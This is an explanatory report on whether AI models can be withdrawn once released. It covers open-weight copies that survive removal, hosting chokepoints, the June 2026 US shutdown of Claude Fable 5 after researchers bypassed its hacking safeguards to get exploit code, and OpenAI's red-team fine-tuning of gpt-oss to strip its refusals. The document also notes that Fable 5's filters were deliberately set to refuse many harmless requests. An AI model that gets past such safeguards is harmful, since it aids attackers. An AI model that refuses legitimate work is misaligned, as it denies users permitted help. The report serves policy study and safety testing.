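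In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and removed it about a day later, saying that they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users had already saved the weights and soon uploaded them again, which the model's Apache 2.0 licence allowed.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released by the company Runway, had been available for much longer. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that its training data included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Fortune (2023) quoted one of them, David Thiel, as saying that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, when its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page was almost two years old.

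IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the removal as an apparent response to its authors, who had been asking hosting sites why they offered the model. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing makes outside pressure a plausible explanation, but Runway did not confirm it.

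People had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before it disappeared, more than any other image generator on the site. Civitai, a site specialising in image models, kept offering it and hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies also returned to Hugging Face. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* labels one copy a mirror with no connection to Runway. Another page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, links to an exact duplicate of Runway's file. Its uploader wanted to preserve the model for purposes such as testing older software.

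On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech by up to four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had removed the code, saying that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Volunteers had put a backup online the day before. After the withdrawal, they made the model more adaptable by writing software to train it on new voices. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirror offers the models with the missing code restored, under Microsoft's MIT licence.

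Microsoft's withdrawal was also incomplete. Its *VibeVoice-TTS* document marks the larger version's weights as "Disabled" but still links to the smaller version's weights.

The clearest case from 2026 is a Hugging Face account that disappeared along with its models. The account had uploaded 936 language models whose safety training other people had deliberately removed, in compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that further copies persist elsewhere, but its data collection ended in March, before the removal, so the data cannot show how many.

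| Model | Who withdrew it and why | Time available first | Copies | Later availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Meta, after a leak | About a week, to approved researchers | Spread before Meta acted | Widely shared; Meta published a successor in July |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Microsoft, after missing a safety test | About a day | Soon after removal | Users' uploads |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | Runway, as a "planned deprecation" | Almost two years | Existed before removal | Several copies on Hugging Face |
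| VibeVoice-TTS (2025) | Microsoft, because of misuse | About ten days | Within a day | Smaller version from Microsoft, larger one from mirrors |
| 936 compressed models (2026) | Unclear | Up to two years | Unknown | Some copies persist, according to 10a Labs |

Acting quickly made little difference, because a single saved copy is enough to restore a model. Suppose one downloader in a thousand, an invented figure, would upload the model again after its removal. The chance that none of 100 downloaders would do so is 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 90%. For 1,000 downloaders it is 37%, and for 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. At 3 million downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b passes 10,000 downloads in under three hours. A publisher might still succeed in withdrawing a model if it notices the mistake within minutes or if very few people download the model.

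Successful withdrawals would be easy to overlook, since few people write about an obscure model that vanished. Withdrawal therefore probably fails less often than the known cases suggest, except for popular models.

These cases are also weak evidence of what a determined effort could achieve. None of the models was known to enable mass harm, and nobody tried very hard to suppress the copies. Runway presented the removal of its model as housekeeping, and Microsoft left some of the VibeVoice weights online. Both Microsoft models had licences that let anyone share them. Large internet companies go much further against known images of child abuse, which they detect automatically and report to the authorities. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, governments and hosting companies would presumably make a comparable effort. That would make copies harder to find, but such efforts have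 not eliminated abuse images.

### How many deleted models survive

Larger studies mostly cover image models that produce sexual content or imitate real people, because hosting sites delete many of these. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that a large number of models moved the next day to an archive site that preserves what other sites remove. Civitai later banned models that imitate real people, and users responded by saving over 5,000 of them and uploading them to Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed up there for almost five months despite repeated removal requests.

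*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had earlier counted 33,804 add-on files on Civitai made to reproduce a real person's likeness. If both figures are about right, this rescue saved only about one in seven. Users may have lost less than that ratio suggests, because other people may have saved more files and the rescuers probably chose the most popular ones. But mass deletion does seem to remove some models that nobody cares enough to preserve.

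Wang and colleagues then examined 8,318 harmful models listed on the archive site and found that Civitai had already banned 997 (12%) of them. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected links from an anonymous forum where people exchange fake sexual images. They traced nearly all the sexual image models to one archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but all were still available through other links.

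Both studies started with models that had survived, so these percentages are not survival rates. The 997 models in the archive would be almost all of the harmful models Civitai banned if it had banned 1,000, but only about 2% if it had banned 50,000. To measure survival, researchers would have to list models before a site deleted them and then search for each one afterwards.

10a Labs found 3,471 original language models without safety training and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies each. One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, so the other originals average fewer than two each, and some presumably have none. An automated classifier sorted the models and nobody checked its accuracy by hand, so the totals are approximate. They still suggest that deleting an original achieves little if it is popular, but may make the model disappear if it is not.

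Deletion is rare for ordinary models. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of 52,227 model pages, or 0.2%, became inaccessible during the study, and some of those may only have been renamed. A company whose software downloaded one of those models each time it started would have had a problem. Open weights guarantee continued access only to people who keep a copy or can find someone else who has.

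### Who moves to a corrected version

Many users are merely careless, and a publisher might hope to reach them with a corrected model. Nobody seems to have directly measured how many users of a faulty open model switch to its replacement. The closest evidence comes from the software that runs the models.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year for servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open models on one's own machines. They tracked five of the security fixes released by Ollama's developers. By February 2026, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the servers that still needed a fix had installed it, depending on the flaw, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared instead.

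The overall share of servers that lacked one of the 2025 fixes fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software. A corrected model might spread in the same way, with new users downloading the correction while many existing users keep the faulty version until they stop using the machine it runs on.

These rates probably understate how often Ollama users in general upgrade. The scan covered only servers whose owners had left them open to the internet, which suggests carelessness. It also identified servers by internet address, so a server that changed its address and then installed the fix would count as one server lost and another gained, rather than as an upgrade.

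The list of installed models from the scans suggests that many servers keep a model after its publisher replaces it. Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, seven months before the scans began. Over the following year, counting each server once a day, the scans found the default version of the original Llama 3 about 515,000 times and the small version of Llama 3.1 about 565,000 times. This is only limited evidence about recalls, because Llama 3.1 was an improvement rather than a safety fix, and some owners may have had both installed but used only the newer one.

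The pattern is similar for Keras, a software library for building AI models. After its developers released an update with critical security fixes, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The paper does not call this rigorous proof.

### What hosting sites could remove

A publisher cannot delete other people's uploads, but a hosting site can. Casper and colleagues think that cutting off the supply of a model can make it much less accessible. Uploads come from relatively few accounts, which supports this. In the 10a Labs data, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. The archive that keeps banned models available therefore depends partly on Hugging Face, whose own rules forbid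 some of them.

Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report harmful uploads, which works badly for files that nobody can recognise. About 80% of the places where Wang and colleagues found the archive's files had no description or an empty one. The site could instead detect the files automatically by computing a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a file's fingerprint. Identical files have the same hash, so the site could block every exact copy of a withdrawn model at upload.

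A very small change to a file defeats this method. The archival page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 links to Runway's exact file and to a second version that stores each number less precisely and has a short label added. The two produce nearly the same images, but their hashes differ. Compression or further training also changes the hash. A site could compare the weights themselves and flag close matches, but this takes more computing and would produce some false alarms.

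Removing a model from the most convenient sources would still affect many people who build software with it. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that use language models without safety training. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, which has its own library of models that users can install with a single command, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models is used in 30% of the projects, largely because it is in Ollama's library. If Ollama removed that family, developers who use it would have to find another source or switch to a different model. Many would probably switch, since there are thousands to choose from, so the removal would reduce use of one model more than it would prevent harm.

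Removing copies from hosting sites is more promising for a model with a unique dangerous ability, because criminals could not switch to another model and fewer of them would know where to find a copy. But the sites would have to agree. Civitai kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway withdrew it, and Wang and colleagues note that the archive site publishes no content policy or procedure for requesting removals. Some developers also prepare for removal. About 9% of the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues collected had descriptions that linked to the same model on other sites.

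### Hosts, hardware and large models

Someone who has a copy also needs a machine to run it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right "chokepoints". The processors that run the largest models are one likely chokepoint, because few people own enough of them.

Even when heavily compressed to four bits (half a byte) each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Holding them would take 18 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. The processors alone would cost about $450,000, at the price of roughly $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues assumed for Llama 3.1. Most users of such a model therefore depend on a hosting company, which can stop serving it.

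If the main hosting companies all refused to run a very large model, most casual users would probably lose access within days, even if thousands of people had saved the file. That would be a substantial partial recall. This is only a guess, because nobody has tried it with a model that people badly wanted.

Customers who rent bare machines are harder to cut off than those who pay for a ready-made service. The cloud company supplies the processors and the customer loads the model, so the company may not know which model is running. Xu and colleagues could see what was on each server only because its owner had left it open. To check private servers, a cloud company would have to inspect its customers' data, and confidentiality is one reason a hospital might run its own model.

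The scan also shows how many companies and countries would have to cooperate. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the daily observations, so warnings or orders to those ten could reach almost half of the exposed servers. The rest were spread across thousands of networks. China accounted for 29% of the observations and the United States for 22%, so American companies and courts could not do this alone, whatever their legal powers. However, most of the models the scan captured were small. The most common one takes up 271 megabytes, less than many phone apps, and does not need a data centre.

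Hosts have little control over small models. Of the models and copies that 10a Labs examined, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If a model of that size turned out to have a dangerous ability, it would be almost impossible to recall once people had downloaded it.

Even for the largest models, refusal by hosts is least effective against the people who may worry governments most. A foreign intelligence agency or a successful ransomware gang can afford $450,000. Either could also rent machines through a front company in a country that doesn't cooperate. A hospital that rents its computing openly would lose the model on the first day. Refusal by hosts therefore cuts off law-abiding users who don't have their own hardware, while the most capable attackers keep their access.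 It may still be worth doing if the main danger comes from large numbers of amateurs.

The protection also weakens with time. The programmer who got LLaMA running on a laptop in March 2023 did so partly by compressing each weight to four bits, which cut the memory needed to about a quarter. AEmotion Studio's mirror of VibeVoice also offers compression for people with smaller graphics cards. Compression has limits and usually reduces quality somewhat, but hardware also gets cheaper. If the price of suitable processors halved every two years, the $450,000 needed for Kimi K3 would fall to about $56,000 in six years. Someone could save the weights on a single external disk today and run them once the hardware became affordable.

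## Who can order a withdrawal, and the June 2026 shutdown of two Claude models

Publishers and hosting companies usually decide whether to stop supplying a model, but a government can also force them to stop. Some people would trust a government with that power more than they would trust a company, while others fear that power more than they fear the models. In June 2026 the US government used it against Anthropic's two most capable models, and both groups can find support for their view in what happened.

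### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the filters to refuse many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

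On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had a reason not to exaggerate the problem because it is a major investor in Anthropic, though it also develops competing models.

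Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to take down Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, but did not explain the threat. Anthropic says that at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call, users had lost access to Fable 5.

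Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order was therefore a poor fit for the problem. Anyone, including an American criminal, could have used the method that Amazon's researchers found. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left that criminal with access while cutting off a hospital in Canada.

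### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

In his letter, Lutnick referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave a fuller account on social media that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness, and the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls.

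Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) adds that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Officials may also have had another worry. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the order.

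If officials believed that a hostile intelligence service could soon exploit the model, it made sense to shut it down before investigating, because they could reverse a mistaken shutdown but could not take back anything the service had already learned from the model.

One of Anthropic's two main objections was that the danger was small. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, called the weakness narrow and said that no tester had yet found a way to bypass the safeguards broadly. The company suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks. It argued that if every narrow weakness justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

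Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tested on the exploit code could write it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

These results come only from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and got Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, though most of them had presumably not seen the report.

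The comparison with other models also doesn't fully address the government's concern. It shows what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but officials may have worried about what a more skilled attacker could get with a similar method. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The company says the reported method exposed none of these special abilities, and the government has not published an analysis that would let outsiders check that claim.

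Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. This objection would be reasonable even if the danger were real, because a company can't easily fix a problem if it doesn't know what the problem is.

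Testimony at a congressional hearing in July partly supported the procedural objection. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models. Members of both parties questioned his bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

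The history between the two sides makes this complaint more serious. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. He may be right, but a government that doesn't have to publish its evidence can't easily prove that it acted for safety reasons and not in retaliation.

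### The repair and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter to recognise the reported method. Anthropic says the filter blocks the method over 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

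An attacker who can keep trying may still get past a filter that works 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to notice and ban. To help detect them, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it admits harms its relations with customers.

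The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

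In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so customers got their model back without any assurance that they could keep it.

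### Why both sides can cite the case

People who want developers to keep the power to withdraw a model can point to the speed of the response. Within about a day of Amazon's call, nobody could exploit the suspected weakness, and when Fable 5 returned, every user got the repaired version. OpenAI had needed about five days to reverse its faulty update of GPT-4o. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have published a better filter, but attackers could have run the model without it.

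The case also weakens their assumption that the developer will decide to act. Anthropic says more about the dangers of AI than most companies, yet it would not withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Either it judged the risk correctly and the government overreacted, or it was too attached to a new product. If the second explanation is right, somebody outside the company needs the power to overrule the developer.

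That outside power is a risk for people who want access that nobody can take away. In this case, customers who had done nothing wrong lost a model overnight. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their software for any tools that called the two models, since staff might not know about some of them. Switching to Claude Opus 4.8 could keep a service running, but the law firm warned that a company might first have to repeat its own validation or check its promises to customers.

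Foreign customers had no say. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build up its own AI, so that it would be independent of other governments. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, although foreign hospitals and banks face the same attackers.

Neither side can show from this case how much harm the shutdown prevented. There is no public evidence that anyone used the weakness in an attack before 12 June, which could mean that there was little danger or that the government acted in time. The harm the shutdown caused is easier to see. The same is likely to be true of most early withdrawals, so a government that withdraws a model before it does harm will usually look as if it overreacted.

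### What an order against Kimi K2.7 could have achieved

Anthropic's list includes Kimi K2.7, which allows a direct comparison with an open model. Anthropic gives only that name, but presumably means Kimi K2.7-Code, a programming model whose weights are public. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026), Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face under a modified MIT licence on 12 June, the same day the US government acted against Anthropic.

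Suppose the government had also wanted to withdraw K2.7 that evening. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had no obvious reason to obey a letter from the US Commerce Secretary. Hugging Face might have removed the download page, and American hosting companies might have stopped running the model for customers. But the weights were also on GitCode, a Chinese site, and other people soon posted copies on Hugging Face. Unsloth converted the model to another file format (*Kimi-K2.7-Code-GGUF*), and a user called The-JDdev mirrored Moonshot's files (*Kimi-K2.7-Code*).

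An order could have made K2.7 less convenient for Americans who rent it or download it from the best-known site, but it could not have disabled saved copies or added filters to them. The government would have had to act before Moonshot published the weights, and at that point only the Chinese authorities had any real power over the company.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Fable 5's customers lost their model for almost three weeks while anyone could download K2.7, which produced the same exploit demonstration. In that case, the shutdown cannot have done much to keep people from using AI for that task, and it was worthwhile only if the weakness could have led to abilities that K2.7 lacked. The two models matched on one fairly easy task, which doesn't show that K2.7 was as dangerous as Fable 5.

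Washington has considered several measures against Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four that officials discussed in 2025:

- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
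- using powers over domestic supply chains
- publishing a warning about Chinese developers

Officials who wanted to limit regulation stopped all four. Interest revived after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for allegedly copying American models.

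All four measures work through companies that obey American law, so they have the same weakness as an outright ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's voluntary framework for testing new models explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

### Whether export law covers a model

It is unclear whether the June order was legal. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law novel, because Anthropic's foreign customers never received the model, only its replies to their requests. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said remote use of cloud software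 is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the existing law did not cover it.

An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so a court may never need to decide the case.

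Export law fits the sending of a file abroad much better than it fits remote use, so the government had to stretch the law to reach a model that Anthropic had kept on its own machines. Yet the same law exempts published weights, which anyone in the world can download, as the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

Companies may comply without waiting for a court to settle the question. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. One person familiar with the June events told Axios the result was a licensing system in practice. An American developer planning an open release could feel the same pressure, although the framework exempts open models once they are released.

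### Europe's power to request a recall

The European Union's AI Act provides for the withdrawal of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission, the EU's executive, may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine providers that don't comply up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

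The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, which seems to give the Commission more discretion over withdrawal and recall than over milder measures. It would probably still want similar evidence for both, since the provider could challenge its decision in court.

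Providers also have procedural rights that Anthropic did not have in June. The Act applies an article from the EU's general product rules that requires the authorities to state their exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, they can act without waiting for a response. If the Commission did this for a model that seemed to threaten hospitals, its procedure might look much like the American one, although it would still have to give reasons.

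These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transitional period for older models. The Commission's AI Office says it will continue to try technical discussions with developers first and may use its formal powers if those aren't enough, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

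Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. He also warns that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate them. He uses the EU's rules for large online platforms as a precedent. The Commission opened cases against X and other companies soon after those rules began to apply, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, and a model can spread around the world in much less time than that.

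It is unclear what a recall would mean for published weights. The Act's definition of recall covers AI systems, meaning finished products built on models, but not the models themselves. If the Commission applied the same definition to models and asked Mistral, a French developer of open models, to recall one, Mistral could delete its download page, warn known users, and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it could not retrieve or switch off copies that people had already downloaded.

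Mistral might still have complied with the law, because the definition depends on a measure's aim and not on its success. On this reading, the law only requires a company to try to recall open weights. The Commission could reasonably fine a company for leaving a dangerous model on its own page, but a fine for copies the company had no way to reach would be much harder to justify.

The Act is also difficult to enforce against developers outside Europe. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that it applies to any model that a developer makes available in the EU, including through Hugging Face. The Act partly exempts open models, but not those that pose a systemic risk, so it can cover a Chinese developer's most capable open model. After DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights.

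*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes this episode and concludes that Europe should place duties on the sites that distribute models, since "a downloadable file" doesn't stop at a border. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release and instead encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand.

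### California's vetoed shutdown duty

A government can order a shutdown only if the developer is able to carry one out. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to make sure, before training, that they could "promptly enact a full shutdown", as Inside Global Tech summarised it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

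The bill largely avoided the question of how a developer could publish weights and still promise to shut the model down. Its definition of a full shutdown covered only the models and modified versions that the developer controlled, not copies on other people's machines. Someone who modified a covered model with less than $10 million of computing also had no duties under the bill, and most people who adapt open models spend far less.

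SB 1047 would therefore have ensured that developers could shut down closed models, without banning open ones. For an open model, the shutdown duty would not have covered copies outside the developer's control, which are the difficult ones to recall. The developer would have had to address the danger from those copies before release, through the safety plan that the bill also required.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

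If an order can work only before publication, an American government that wants to stop a dangerous open model must prevent its publication. This could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak.

Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different, because they mainly serve as instructions for machines. People don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects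 a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The opposite view, from another Lawfare article, is that language models are themselves "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply their strictest test, which requires a government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and keep it as narrow as possible. A ban aimed at models that help people build biological weapons might pass that test, but a general ban on powerful open models probably would not.

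Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a third position, in between. It argues that a chatbot's replies are not really messages from one human to another, since its makers may disagree with them or never have thought of them. But it doesn't claim that governments can regulate models without regard to free speech. It seems safest for legislators to assume that free speech still matters, because a government could, for example, use a safety rule to suppress a model whose political answers it disliked.

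In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle also considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts eventually require them. The Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* is one example of such protections. Within a short fixed time, a censor had to approve a film or go to court to stop it. The censor also had to prove that the law did not protect the film, and could not delay a judge's final decision for long.

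Rules like these would have addressed much of Anthropic's complaint about the June order. They would be riskier for open weights, because a regulator may need months to test a model properly. If it missed the deadline and the developer was then free to publish, the government could not recall the weights even if it later won in court. A longer deadline would reduce that risk, but it would also let officials delay a harmless model by taking their time.

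## Whether dangers can be found or removed before weights are published

Published weights can't be recalled, so a developer, like a regulator with a deadline, has only one chance to stop a dangerous release. Some developers therefore test more thoroughly before publishing, or try to build a model that can't do much harm no matter who has it. For open release of very capable models to be acceptable, these precautions have to compensate for the inability to recall them.

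The earlier illustration for closed models gives a rough idea of what that requires. In it, withdrawing a dangerous model has about a 46% chance of working. Suppose also that tests before release catch 80% of dangerous models. Out of 100 dangerous models, a developer that only hosts its models would release 20 and successfully withdraw about nine, leaving 11 in use. A developer that publishes weights would leave all 20 in use, and would need tests that catch 89% to leave only 11. The real difference is probably smaller, because a model may do harm before it is withdrawn. But developers of closed models can adopt better tests too, so open developers would have to be more careful than their closed rivals to be as safe.

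### Testing the worst version of gpt-oss

Developers of open models have often estimated the danger of misuse by counting how many unsafe requests a model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tests the wrong model, since a determined attacker will alter the published one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, these researchers, who work at the company, made the most dangerous version of the model they could and tested that version.

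OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. It trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. It trained another to be as good as possible at risky biology, partly by searching the web, and a third to be good at hacking, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI kept all three versions to itself.

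One of the biology tests shows why the retraining matters. The test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The published gpt-oss scores roughly zero because it refuses to answer, but the retrained version scored higher than the experts. A developer that had tested only the published model would have missed this capability because of the refusals.

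OpenAI compared the retrained versions with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two scored about the same on average. The hacking version never scored higher than o3, and neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, even when retrained with OpenAI's best methods.

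Compared with other open models, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, scoring three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. But on most of OpenAI's own tests, another open model already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities that anyone could download. Even that may be an overestimate, because they retrained only their own model, and DeepSeek's would probably have scored higher after the same retraining.

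In July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its open-weight model, planned for the following week, because it needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out, and that releasing them was new for OpenAI. The company published the weights on 5 August, less than four weeks later. The delay did users little harm, and OpenAI could still decide not to publish while it was learning more about the model.

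The study shows what gpt-oss could do with the methods of mid-2025, and may understate even that, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple. They did not test the model's ability to improve AI systems, another danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near dangerous in that respect. Anyone who kept a copy can also apply methods that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. Researchers applied a new method to GPT-J twenty months after its release.

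*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes a more general warning from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

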